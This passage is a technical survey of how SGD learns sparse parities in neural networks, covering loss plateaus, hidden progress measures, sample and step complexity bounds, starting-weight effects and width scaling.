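A batch of 32 examples is far too small to show a signal of 0.0011. Each step moves a hidden weight a little in the right direction and adds a much larger random error, so the weight behaves like a random walk with a slight drift. Over t steps, the useful movement grows in proportion to t, while the accumulated error grows only in proportion to √t.

The drift overtakes the error once the total number of examples, t × B, reaches the figure in the last table. For 51 input bits and k = 4, that takes about 12,000 steps with batches of 32, or one step with a batch of 380,000. On this account, small batches can work as well as large ones, and the loss would stay flat for most of that time.

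This explanation assumes that the weights stay close enough to their starting point for the average gradient not to change much. Barak and colleagues have no proof that this holds for ordinary networks and small batches, and they suspect that it often fails. Holding the weights still until enough data had come in would be a better way to measure the first gradient. SGD instead updates the weights as it goes, so errors in its gradient estimates shift the point at which it measures the gradient. They suggest that this is why training times grow faster with n on large problems than on small ones. But the movement can also help. When they trained a single neuron with a sine activation, its Fourier gap started somewhat below majority's and then grew during training, which their theory does not cover.

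### Why the accuracy barely moves

The random-walk picture explains why the hidden weights take so long to stand out, but not why the accuracy then rises so suddenly. To study that, Barak and colleagues designed a network whose training equations they could analyse exactly, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the n inputs into k blocks of n′ = n/k, computes a weighted sum in each block and multiplies the sums:

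$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k} w_i\cdot x_{P_i},$$

where $x_{P_i}$ stands for the inputs in block i. The hidden set must have exactly one member in each block. With 51 switches and k = 3, there are three blocks of 17 and 4,913 possible hidden sets, out of 20,825 without the restriction.

Let $v_i$ be the weight on the hidden switch in block i. The blocks are independent, so the average gradient of the correlation loss splits into one factor per block. For a weight in block i, every other block j contributes the correlation between its sum and its hidden switch, which is $v_j$. Block i contributes 1 if the weight belongs to its hidden switch and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore $-\prod_{j\ne i}v_j$ on the hidden weight and exactly zero on every other weight in the block, so the analysis of this network doesn't need a separate proof of a Fourier gap.

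When the steps are very small, training follows a differential equation, known as gradient flow:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\prod_{j\neq i}v_j .$$

Each hidden weight grows at a rate that depends on the others. If all weights start at 1, the hidden ones stay equal, and their shared value v follows $dv/dt=v^{k-1}$. For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The hidden weights reach 2 at t = 0.5 and only 10 at t = 0.9.

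Accuracy depends on how v compares with the noise from the rest of its block. Let q be the probability that the other n′ − 1 switches in a block add up to less than v in size. When they do, the block's sum has the same sign as its hidden switch. Otherwise, its sign is equally likely to match or not, so the sign's correlation with the hidden switch is q. The blocks are independent, so these correlations multiply, and the accuracy is $(1+q^k)/2$. With blocks of 100 switches and k = 3, q is about 0.16 at the start and the accuracy is 50.2%. When the hidden weights have tripled, q is 0.31 and the accuracy is only 51.5%.

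Barak and colleagues' Theorem 6 turns this into a statement about the whole run. For k of at least 3, let T(0.49) be the time when the error first reaches 49% and T(0) the time when it reaches zero. Then

$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)}\;\ge\;1-O\big((n')^{1-k/2}\big).$$

With blocks of 100 and all weights starting at 1, the error stays above 49% for about 67% of the run when k = 3, 96% when k = 4 and 99.7% when k = 5. For k = 3, this share reaches 97% only with blocks of 10,000. A version of the theorem holds for random starting weights whenever the product of the hidden weights is positive, which happens half the time. Otherwise the hidden weights shrink at first.

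The theorem concerns the error rate, whereas the correlation loss in this network equals $-\prod_i v_i$ on average and falls from the start of training, going from −1 to −27 as the hidden weights triple. But with three blocks of 100, the output typically has a magnitude of about 1,000, so this change is small compared with the variation between examples. Progress in this network is continuous, but it can't be seen from the error rate alone.

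The result above is for gradients without sampling error. Theorem 7 includes that error and covers SGD with any batch size, including one. With a suitable schedule of learning rates, the network learns the hidden set in about $(n/k)^{2k-1}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is probably too pessimistic, because the proof allows for the largest possible gradient from a single example, which is of order $(n')^{k-1}$, although its typical size is only about $(n')^{(k-1)/2}$. Using the typical size in the same argument suggests about $(n')^k$ steps, in line with the lower bound for methods that work from averages. Nobody seems to have proved this sharper estimate for the disjoint-PolyNet.

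### Flat ground, and how long it takes to cross

Parities can be hard to learn even without poor local minima, where the loss stops falling because every small change to the weights would raise it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a family of networks built as trees of small tensors, which can represent the parity of all n bits exactly. It proves that no local minimum of the relevant type, one with the smallest possible weights, prevents the network from learning that parity. Parities are still hard for gradient descent because the loss surface is flat, for the reasons in the previous section.

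A related kind of plateau occurs in networks that start with very small weights. Training passes close to a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some nearby weights give a lower loss. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives the timing for networks without a nonlinear activation. If the starting weights have scale ρ, training stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time of order one.

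In the disjoint-PolyNet equation, a parity of more bits can take much longer to learn when the hidden weights start at ρ = 0.01 instead of 1. For k = 2 the equation is dv/dt = v, and v reaches 1 after log(1/ρ), or about 4.6 units of time, the same form as in linear networks. For k = 3 it takes 99 units, and for k = 4 about 5,000. For k ≥ 3 the time grows like $\rho^{-(k-2)}$, because the gradient on each weight is a product of k − 1 small numbers.

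*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a more general description of training from small weights. During a plateau, dormant neurons slowly turn towards useful directions, and each sharp drop in the loss comes when one of them grows rapidly. This resembles the account for parities, but the paper's proofs cover other cases, such as modular addition and certain linear networks. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, also trace plateaus to saddles, in a minimal model of an ordinary network. Few proofs cover the whole of training. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists results for linear networks and two-layer nonlinear ones with specific training data, and describes the general case, especially deeper networks, as open.

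### Evidence that SGD is not searching at random

A simpler explanation for a long plateau followed by sudden success is that SGD searches at random until it finds the hidden bits. In that case, it would make no gradual progress during the plateau. Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks behave this way.

The clearest test of whether SGD searches at random used the distribution of training times over a million random trials. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so its success times are most concentrated at the start. About 0.7% of its runs would finish within the first hundredth of the median time, or about 7,000 in a million. SGD had a long tail of slow runs but no successes near the start. This is evidence against random search, and also against a search through a fixed list of candidates, which would succeed early about as often.

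They also trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights on different random batches. The loss curves and training times were similar across these repeats and differed much more between sets of starting weights. If SGD relied on its noise to find the hidden bits, training times should have varied widely with the sequence of batches. The results are what one would expect if the starting weights determine how strong the first signal is and the batches only reveal it.

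Training time also depended on k, although nothing in the starting weights favours functions of few switches. The chance that random weights land close to a correct solution is exponentially small in n, so a random search through weight space should take exponentially long in n whatever k is. On small problems the observed time grew only like a power of n, with an exponent that increased with k. On larger problems the exponent increased further, which would not happen in an exhaustive search over sets of k switches. Each of these observations could have other explanations, but together they make random search very hard to defend. The lack of early successes is the strongest evidence against it.

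### Measuring hidden progress

If SGD makes progress during the plateau, some quantity other than the loss should track it. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict how much longer training will take. A memoryless random search has no progress measure, because its past doesn't help predict how much longer it will run.

Their example is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

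$$\rho(w_{0:t})=\max_i\,\big|\,w_{t,i}-w_{0,i}\,\big| .$$

If n weights moved randomly without drift, the largest movement after t steps would grow roughly like √t. Drift in the weights on the hidden bits adds a term that grows like t and eventually dominates. The largest movement can be tracked without knowing which bits are hidden, whereas the Fourier gap requires that knowledge. In the experiments, the largest movement rose steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it was clearly distinguishable from what random walks without drift would produce.

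Plots of the individual weights show the same pattern in more detail. The weights on the hidden bits gradually separate from the others, but the loss drops only when they exceed all of the irrelevant weights. In wider networks, different neurons reach that stage at different times, so the loss can fall in several steps instead of one.

The progress measure is weaker evidence than the mechanism it comes from. Barak and colleagues use it to rule out memoryless search and to show that progress can be visible in some other quantity while loss and accuracy are flat, not to forecast when a given run will succeed. They admit that their definition allows trivial measures, such as the number of steps taken so far by a program that tries candidates in a fixed order.

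Some networks learn sparse parities without a plateau. With the activation $z^k$ and a width of 1,000, the error on a parity of three bits out of 50 falls steadily from the start, and faster with more neurons or larger batches. Barak and colleagues found that ReLU networks keep their plateau at every batch size they tried, but they leave the cause of this difference open. Long plateaus are therefore common but not inevitable when networks learn sparse parities.

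### Plateaus beyond a single parity

Later experiments gave mixed results on whether hidden progress occurs in other tasks and whether the same measures detect it. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applied three measures to a network deciding whether two integers have the same parity. The network fits its training set first and generalises only later. The movement of the weights levelled off early in training, too early to signal generalisation. A loss restricted to the components that matter for the final solution began to fall only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the ordinary test loss. The third measure changed at about the same time as the test loss. So a measure derived from how networks learn sparse parity can be uninformative on other tasks.

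*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that do not rely on the structure of a particular task, and reports that they revealed hidden progress in every setting it tested. They are harder to interpret than a Fourier gap, which points directly to the hidden bits.

Changes in the weights do not prove that the network is already computing something useful. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) raises this objection to the earlier measures, including the one for parity. Its experiments searched the networks' activations for the intermediate results that each task's algorithm needs, and found them well before the loss dropped. This is stronger evidence of learning than weight changes, but it comes from algorithmic tasks other than parity.

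Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to decide which parts of the input to combine. During the plateau, the networks often had a partial solution, their outputs were repetitive, and their attention improved slowly. Changing the attention directly made a considerable difference to the plateau's length, which is good evidence that slow learning of attention was causing the plateau. They also found repetitive outputs, and internal representations that were nearly parallel, early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

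Sometimes the choice of score hides progress. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) trained transformers on a parity task with 12 output bits, using a fixed training set. It measured block accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if all 12 bits are right. If each bit were independently right 90% of the time, block accuracy would be only 28%. Accuracy on single bits was rising well before block accuracy crossed 80%. A finer score does not help in this way for a single sparse parity, because the output is one bit and the predictions stay close to chance for most of the plateau.

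When a network learns many such tasks at once, the plateaus can disappear from the total loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) trained networks on collections of sparse parities that appeared with different frequencies. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but at different times for different tasks. The drop in the weighted total loss was much smoother than the drop for the median task, and 22.6 times broader.

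The same work combined parities with the logical operation NAND, which outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. On such a task, the loss can fall when the network has learned only one of two parities. The network can then predict the output with certainty half of the time, and the rest of the time the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This leaves exactly half a bit of uncertainty on average, and the loss on one task paused near that level until the network learned the second parity. A plain parity of all the switches would have no such intermediate level.

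Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove a similar result for a different family of targets. Their inputs are Gaussian instead of bits, and the target is a sum of many terms, each with its own hidden direction and weight. Under online SGD, the loss on each term stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly, at a time that they calculate precisely. When the weights follow a power law, these drops add up to a total loss that falls smoothly as a power of the number of steps.

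## How many steps and examples does SGD need?

Learning a sparse parity with SGD takes about n^k arithmetic operations in total and about n^(k-1) examples. Researchers often quote only the n^k figure for the computation, which doesn't determine the number of steps.

A run on m fresh examples takes on the order of r × n × m operations. The single ReLU neuron of the previous section needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples, and so about $n^k$ operations. The learner can take one step on a batch of all the examples, or about $n^{k-1}$ steps on one example each, as long as the weights do not move far enough during those steps to spoil the signal.

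A very wide network can also reduce the number of examples. Singh and colleagues construct one with a group of k neurons for every set of k − 1 switches. Within a group, the learner combines the gradients on the weights of switch i into one number. That number is close to 1 if adding switch i to the group's set gives the hidden set, and close to 0 otherwise. This gap does not shrink as n grows, so one step using on the order of log n examples finds the hidden set. However, the network needs 3,675 neurons for n = 50 and k = 3, and this number grows like $n^{k-1}$.

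| Learner | Neurons | Steps | Examples | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron, one large batch | 1 | 1 | $n^{k-1}$ | $n^k$ |
| One ReLU neuron, one example per step | 1 | $n^{k-1}$ | $n^{k-1}$ | $n^k$ |
| A group of neurons for every set of k − 1 switches | $n^{k-1}$ | 1 | $\log n$ | $n^k$ |

The table omits constant factors everywhere, and logarithmic factors in every column except the number of examples. It also covers only finding the hidden set, and the network needs further training before it predicts the labels. The number of steps a network takes to learn a parity means little without the batch size and the width.

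### What the experiments counted

Barak and colleagues counted steps for fifteen kinds of network, each trained on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with hidden sets of two, three and four bits. Six were ordinary two-layer networks with ReLU or $z^k$ activations and widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. Eight had a single neuron whose activation can represent a parity by itself, such as a sine wave or a zigzag, with or without a trainable output weight. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies k weighted sums of the input.

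They combined these with eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions, which makes 13,365 combinations. For each one they tried four learning rates, with 25 random runs at each. Every combination had at least one learning rate at which five or more of the 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps.

The accuracy test is strict, because no wrong parity could reach 100% on 8,192 examples by luck. The other half of the criterion is lenient, since it requires only five successes out of 25 at the best of four learning rates. The results therefore show that SGD can learn small parities in almost any reasonable set-up, but a single run may well fail.

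The limit of 100,000 steps is also high enough for a program to test every possible hidden set at one per step, since there are only 27,405 ways to choose four of 30 bits. The runs with a batch size of 1 are more informative because they used at most 100,000 examples, which is well below $30^4$ = 810,000 and a few times $30^3$ = 27,000. At least on this problem, SGD needs fewer than $n^k$ examples.

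Barak and colleagues summarise the step counts as at most $c\,n^{\alpha k}$, where c and α are small constants that depend on the network. The range of n is narrow for fitting an exponent. Between 10 and 30 bits, $n^3$ grows by a factor of 27 and $n^4$ by a factor of 81, and a logarithmic factor or a change in the best learning rate could hide part of that difference. The exponent also rises on larger problems, so extrapolating from the small cases is unreliable. If the number of steps grows like $n^3$ up to 30 bits and like $n^4$ beyond that, a problem with 300 bits takes 10,000 times as many steps as one with 30, while the small-case fit predicts 1,000 times.

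Some networks were more sensitive to batch size. Two-layer networks with only k neurons, the minimum needed to represent the parity, succeeded only with batches of at least 16 examples. The same was true of small transformers, which Barak and colleagues trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight.

### A convergence theorem for ReLU networks

Barak and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with the hinge loss. It requires an even k, an odd n that is large compared with $k^4$, and starting weights of +1 or −1 drawn in a particular symmetric way. The width must be at least of order $2^k k\log(k/\varepsilon)$ and the batch size at least of order $n^k\log(n/\varepsilon)$. With suitable learning rates and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the expected loss then falls to ε within about

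$$\frac{k^3r^2n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps. For fixed k and ε, that makes n steps on $n^k$ examples each, or $n^{k+1}$ examples in total. Since the width does not depend on n, the arithmetic is of order $n^{k+2}$, which exceeds the statistical-query lower bound by a factor of $n^2$.

A batch of $n^{k-1}$ examples is enough to identify the hidden bits, but a plain gradient step needs a larger one. At $B=n^{k-1}$, the sampling error in each gradient entry is about as large as the signal on a hidden bit, and the errors across all the other entries add up to about √n times as much. After the step, the neuron's weighted sum would therefore depend mostly on irrelevant bits. A batch n times larger reduces the total error to the size of the signal. The correct bits then emerge in a single step, and the remaining steps turn them into accurate predictions.

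### Removing the extra factors of n

Kou and colleagues avoid the larger batch by discarding small gradient entries. Their network uses the activation $z^k$, starting weights of +1 or −1, and output weights $a_j$ that are also +1 or −1 and never change. They train with sign SGD, which looks only at the direction of each gradient entry:

$$w\leftarrow(1-\lambda\eta)\,w+\eta\,s .$$

Here λ is the weight decay strength, and s is 0 if the gradient entry is smaller than a threshold and otherwise +1 or −1, whichever reduces the loss.

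The mechanism is easy to follow when λ = 1. With this activation, the average gradient on an irrelevant weight is zero. Given enough examples, its measured gradient falls below the threshold, so s is 0 and the weight is multiplied by 1 − η at every step. On a hidden weight, s has the sign of the neuron's output weight times the product of its other hidden weights. If the output weight equals the product of all k hidden weights, s equals the weight, so the push offsets the decay and the weight stays at +1 or −1. In the other neurons, about half of the total, the push adds to the decay and all their weights shrink towards zero.

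The surviving neurons therefore keep their hidden weights and lose everything else. The irrelevant weights shrink exponentially, so it takes only on the order of log n steps until even n of them together have no effect. The final network works because the surviving neurons cover all $2^k$ patterns of signs on the hidden bits. For k = 2, one neuron of each pattern gives

$$2(x_1+x_2)^2-2(x_1-x_2)^2=8x_1x_2,$$

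which has the sign of the label on every input. For general k the output is $k!\,2^k$ times the label. Random starting weights cover all the patterns if the width is somewhat larger than $2^k$, and this is why the required width does not depend on n.

Each step needs a fresh batch of about $n^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, because a single example's gradient has a typical size of $n^{(k-1)/2}$ and the signal has constant size. The total is

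$$\underbrace{2^{\Theta(k)}}_{\text{neurons}}\times\underbrace{n}_{\text{weights per neuron}}\times\underbrace{n^{k-1}}_{\text{examples}}=2^{\Theta(k)}\,n^k ,$$

where $2^{\Theta(k)}$ stands for 2 to some constant times k. This matches the statistical-query bound in n. For n = 50 and k = 4, leaving out logarithms, it means 125,000 examples and 6.25 million operations per neuron. The log n steps sound cheap only because each one processes $n^{k-1}$ examples.

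The theorem holds for k up to the order of √n, but its set-up favours the learner. The exponent in the activation is k, so the learner must know the size of the hidden set in advance. Using sign SGD is less artificial, since with small steps it behaves much like Adam.

For k = 2, a 2023 result is much closer to ordinary practice. Glasgow proved that plain SGD learns from about n examples on a ReLU network whose width grows only as a power of log n. Three years earlier, Ji and Telgarsky's proof for the same problem required about $n^2$ examples and a width of $n^8$, which is 39 trillion neurons for 50 inputs. Upper bounds like these depend on the proof technique, and SGD may need far fewer examples and neurons in practice.

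Learning from few examples can also take a huge amount of computation. Suzuki and colleagues (2023) proved that a network trained with added noise learns any k-sparse parity from about n examples, but their result requires the width and the number of steps to both be exponential in n.

| Result | Hidden bits | Width | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | 2 | $n^8$ | $n^2$ | $n^2$ |
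| Glasgow | 2 | power of $\log n$ | $n$ | power of $\log n$ |
| Barak and colleagues | k, even | $2^{\Theta(k)}$ | $n^{k+1}$ | $n$ |
| Kou and colleagues | k | $2^{\Theta(k)}$ | $n^{k-1}$ | $\log n$ |
| Suzuki and colleagues | k | $e^n$ | $n$ | $e^n$ |

The table follows Kou and colleagues' comparison, with the error level fixed and logarithmic factors omitted from the examples column.

### The conjecture for online training

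None of these theorems covers the setup most experimenters use, which is plain SGD with small batches on an ordinary network and k of at least 3. Barak and colleagues' own small-batch theorem is for the disjoint-PolyNet, and its exponent of 2k − 1 is probably too high. For ordinary networks, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture in *SGD learning on neural networks* that online SGD with one fresh example per step learns a k-sparse parity in about $n^{k-1}$ steps, and no faster, for k of at least 2. Each step takes n operations per neuron, so a network of fixed size would need about $n^k$ operations.

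The conjecture concerns fully connected networks of polynomial size, trained on the squared loss from initial weights whose distribution has no preferred direction. These conditions exclude networks specially built to run Gaussian elimination inside SGD. The conjecture also extends to any target that depends on a few hidden coordinates. In this general form, the leap replaces k, where the leap is the largest number of new coordinates that the learner must find at once.

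The proof in the same work covers only Gaussian inputs and a two-layer network with a smooth activation, with the two layers trained separately and an extra projection after each step. Experiments support the result for inputs of +1 and −1. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz trained 300 sigmoid neurons on 100 input bits. Their target forced the network to find four new hidden bits at a time, and each such stage took roughly $n^3$ steps.

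*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) reviews what theorists have settled since. The lower bound holds for gradient descent on exact averages with added noise, and Kou and colleagues proved that a close relative of SGD reaches it. No one has yet proved that the same limit is both a lower and an upper bound for plain SGD on a standard network.

### Fewer examples by reusing them

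Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz also conjecture that a learner allowed to reuse examples needs only about $n^{k/2}$ examples, and at least n. The difference is large even on small problems, as these figures for n = 50 show, with constants and logarithms left out.

| k | Examples with reuse, $n^{k/2}$ | Examples online, $n^{k-1}$ | Operations per neuron online, $n^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
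| 3 | 354 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 6.25 million |
| 6 | 125,000 | 312.5 million | 15.6 billion |

The conjecture is compatible with the lower bound of about $n^k$ on the product of weights, steps and batch size. A narrow network has about n weights and a full batch would contain $n^{k/2}$ examples, so training would need at least $n^{k/2-1}$ steps. For n = 50 and k = 4, the minimum is 50 passes over 2,500 examples. Reusing examples this way would require less data but the same 6.25 million operations as before.

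The best evidence that a gradient method can reach an exponent of one half comes from a related problem. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, study Gaussian inputs with a label that depends only on the input's projection onto one hidden direction. Here the generative exponent s measures the difficulty. It is the smallest degree s at which knowing the label changes the average of the corresponding Hermite polynomial of the projection. (Hermite polynomials play the role for Gaussian inputs that parities play for bits.)

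Plain online SGD needs about $n^{s-1}$ examples on this problem, by the same signal-to-noise comparison used for parities. The statistical-query bound is only $n^{s/2}$, for s of at least 2. Chen and colleagues prove that a gradient method modified to perturb the weights reaches that bound up to logarithmic factors. In their experiment with s = 4, the number of examples needed grew roughly as $n^2$, as the theorem predicts.

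This result supports the conjecture for parities only indirectly. Several methods for the Gaussian problem do better by transforming the label, for instance by squaring it, and reusing a batch can have a similar effect. This lowers the exponent to 2 or less for any polynomial target. A parity's label takes only two values, so every function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label, and transforming it reveals nothing new. Bits may also be harder inputs than Gaussians. Kou and colleagues point out that the known lower bound for learners that only correlate the label with functions of the input is $n^{k/2}$ for Gaussian inputs but $n^{k-1}$ for bits. The $n^{k/2}$ figure for parities therefore remains a conjecture, and a less secure one than the figure for online training.

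Amani and colleagues used these counts to design a task for language models. Given 16 random bits, the model writes 16 pairs of bits. It can choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second must equal the parity of that bit, one input bit and the previous pair's second bit. The training set had 1,024 examples. A small language model (Llama 3.2 1B) learned the output format from them but not the parities, and further training that rewarded correct answers did not help. The model did learn the parities when training first gave it most of a correct answer to complete, then gave it less as it improved.

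Their explanation is that a revealed answer has two valid endings, which differ in the last free bit and in the parity that follows it. From the two endings, the model can learn that the free bit belongs to the hidden set. This reduces a three-bit parity to a two-bit one and the number of examples needed from about $n^2$ to about $n$. The failure of ordinary training fits this theory, because the last parity can depend on any of 47 earlier bits, so $n^2$ is about 2,200, more than twice the size of the training set. But the experiment used only one problem size and one training set size, so it cannot measure the exponent of $n$. Revealing the answer also makes a correct ending much easier to hit by chance, which could explain part of the improvement.

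### When the starting weights decide the outcome

The distribution of the starting weights seems to matter little when the hidden set is small. Barak and colleagues' runs succeeded from uniform, Gaussian and ±1 weights, although both main theorems above assume ±1. But for a parity of all or nearly all the input bits, the starting weights can determine whether training works.

A calculation by Shoshani and Shamir shows why the two cases differ. Take a neuron with Gaussian weights w, and let $c_S$ be the correlation between its on/off pattern and the parity of S. To average $c_S^2$ over the weights, write the square as a product over two independent inputs x and x′. The weights then enter only through the probability that both inputs switch the neuron on, which depends on the angle between them:

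$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[c_S^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[\chi_S(x)\chi_S(x')\;\frac{\pi-\arccos(x\cdot x'/n)}{2\pi}\right].$$

We can expand the fraction as a power series in the overlap $x\cdot x'/n$. The j-th power of the overlap contains products of at most j different switches, so it has no correlation with a parity of more than j switches. Every term before the |S|-th therefore vanishes, and the remaining terms are small because two random inputs barely overlap.

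For a small set with an odd number of switches, the first nonzero term is of order $n^{-|S|}$. The typical correlation is therefore of order $n^{-|S|/2}$, the same scaling as for a neuron with all weights equal. This scaling fits the experiments with sparse parities. It does not prove convergence, because the typical size of the correlation does not guarantee that the gradients on the hidden bits stand out from the rest in enough neurons.

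For large sets, the correlation is much larger for a neuron with all weights equal than for a Gaussian neuron. With 101 inputs and the parity of all of them, it is about 0.04 for the equal-weight neuron, while the root-mean-square correlation for a Gaussian neuron is below 0.00001.

Equal weights do well here because of a simple identity. If every weight is +1 or −1, then

$$\prod_{i=1}^n x_i=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n w_i\Big)\,(-1)^{(n-w\cdot x)/2}.$$

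The exponent counts the inputs whose sign differs from their weight, so the neuron's weighted sum determines the parity of all the bits, up to a sign that is fixed for each neuron. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, use this to prove that a two-layer ReLU network with ±1 starting weights learns the full parity perfectly in a polynomial number of steps, with any batch size. One exact gradient step on the output layer is enough if the network has on the order of $n^4$ neurons, or $n^2$ if the activation is capped at 5. For 50 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 6.25 million neurons, or 2,500 with the cap. The result extends to parities that omit a fixed number of bits, but with a higher power of $n$.

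If the starting weights are Gaussian instead of ±1 and the rest of the training stays the same, the network's accuracy remains at chance after any polynomial number of noisy gradient steps, for every hidden set that contains at least half of the bits. Like Abbe and Sandon's argument, the proof compares true labels with coin-toss labels, but it uses only the average gradients before training starts. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues call the mean squared difference between these two gradients the gradient alignment, and training fails when it is exponentially small. Unlike the counting argument for statistical queries, this proof works for a single fixed target.

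Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues also studied starting weights between the two extremes by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the ±1 weights. Training still learns the full parity when σ is at most a constant divided by n. They expect training to fail when σ is a large enough constant, and have proved the main part of that claim, the bound for the hidden layer. The range between is open, but a rough estimate suggests that training still succeeds for some σ above 1/n. The possible values of the weighted sum are 2 apart, and noise shifts the sum by about σ√n on a typical input, so the noise should have little effect until σ approaches 1/√n.

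The advantage of ±1 weights does not extend to medium-sized hidden sets. With 50 inputs, there are 1,225 parities of 48 bits but about 126 trillion of 25 bits. Abbe and Sandon's lower bound applies again whenever k and n − k both grow with n.

A favourable start also doesn't help if training later reaches a flat region. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* describes a point where its tree-shaped network has, in effect, learned half of the full parity. A path to lower loss exists from there, because the network has no poor local minima of the relevant type. But along any such path, the loss falls no faster than roughly the (n/2)-th power of the distance moved, where n is the number of inputs. With 50 inputs, a move of 0.1 reduces the loss by something like $10^{-25}$, far too little for a training run to detect.

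## Does a wider network need fewer training steps?

Widening an ordinary network reduces the number of training steps it needs only up to a point. The lower bound does not explain this limit, because it constrains only the product of weights, steps and batch size. It would allow a network with a thousand times more neurons to finish in a thousandth of the steps. Exhaustive search can use extra size this way because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, a learner can test many candidate sets in parallel and so take fewer steps. For SGD to get the same benefit, neurons that all train on the same batch would have to do different parts of the work.

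### Networks with up to three million neurons

Barak and colleagues found that the number of training steps fell with width among the narrowest networks, then levelled off. They trained two-layer networks on three-bit parities with 30, 40 and 50 inputs, using every width from 1 to 10, then 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 3 million. They did 1,000 runs at each setting, all with batches of 128 fresh examples and a learning rate of 0.1.

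They compared SGD's training time with the expected time for many random searches run in parallel. With 40 inputs there are 9,880 candidate sets. If each neuron tested one random set per step, ten neurons would need about 990 steps on average, 100 neurons about 99, and 1,000 neurons about ten. The widest network has 300 times as many neurons as there are candidate sets, so it would almost certainly finish in one step. SGD showed no speed-up of this kind.

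The lack of early successes among SGD runs supports the same conclusion. With random search, the first of 100 independent copies to succeed would finish about 100 times sooner, on average, than a single copy. The speedup from taking the fastest of 100 SGD runs is much smaller.

Width did make very slow runs rarer. A wide network is likely to contain some neurons whose initial weights suit the hidden set, while a narrow one may have none.

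A network of one or two neurons cannot represent a three-bit parity, so Barak and colleagues counted it as successful once its accuracy reached 55%. The left end of the curve therefore reflects an easier goal than the rest. They also kept the learning rate and batch size the same at every width, whereas their main experiments used the best of four learning rates. Tuning the rate for each width might move the plateau, though the saving would have to be a factor of thousands to match random search.

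Past the plateau, extra neurons only add arithmetic. A network of 3 million neurons does a thousand times as much arithmetic per step as one of 3,000 and needs about the same number of steps.

### Why extra neurons stop helping

When every starting weight is +1 or −1, the neurons' first gradients differ only in sign. The neurons all see the same examples, and each needs about the same number of them before the drift in its weights exceeds the sampling error, so a thousand such neurons reach that point at about the same time as one.

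Gaussian starting weights give some neurons a stronger signal than others, but this advantage grows slowly with width. A neuron's signal on a hidden switch is approximately proportional to the product of its weights on the other hidden switches. Take k = 3 and measure weights in standard deviations. Among 1,000 neurons, about one has all three hidden weights larger than 1.64 in size, so its signal is at least 2.7 times that of a neuron whose hidden weights are all 1. Among a million neurons, about one has all three larger than 2.58, which makes its signal at least 6.6 times as strong as that same neuron's. The number of examples needed falls with the square of the signal, so a thousandfold increase in width reduces it by a factor of about six. If the weights come from a uniform distribution, none can exceed 1.73 standard deviations, so the signal is at most three times that of a neuron whose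 hidden weights are all 1, however wide the network is.

The usual scaling of the starting weights gives another reason to expect a plateau. Barak and colleagues describe their uniform starting weights as following the Xavier convention. In its original form, this makes the weights of both layers shrink like 1/√r when the width r is much larger than n. Write $w_j=a_j/\sqrt r$ and $u_j=c_j/\sqrt r$, where $a_j$ and $c_j$ do not shrink. For ReLU neurons without biases, the output is then an average over neurons,

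$$f(x)=\frac1r\sum_{j=1}^{r}c_j\,\sigma(a_j\cdot x),$$

and one SGD step on an example (x, y) changes the rescaled weights by

$$\Delta a_j=-\eta\,\ell'\,c_j\,\mathbf 1[a_j\cdot x>0]\,x,\qquad \Delta c_j=-\eta\,\ell'\,\sigma(a_j\cdot x),$$

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The width has dropped out of both updates. Neurons affect each other only through f, and once there are enough of them to estimate that average well, adding more changes almost nothing. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports that networks with a scaling of this type, in which the hidden features keep moving at any width, reach their infinite-width behaviour at realistic sizes.

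Another common convention shrinks only the output weights. The hidden weights then move less as the network widens, and training approaches the kernel regime. A kernel method could still succeed at this problem size, since the bound for kernel methods requires at least 4,940 examples to halve the error at n = 40 and k = 3, which is only 39 batches of 128. So the plateau at very large widths may have a different cause from the plateau at moderate widths.

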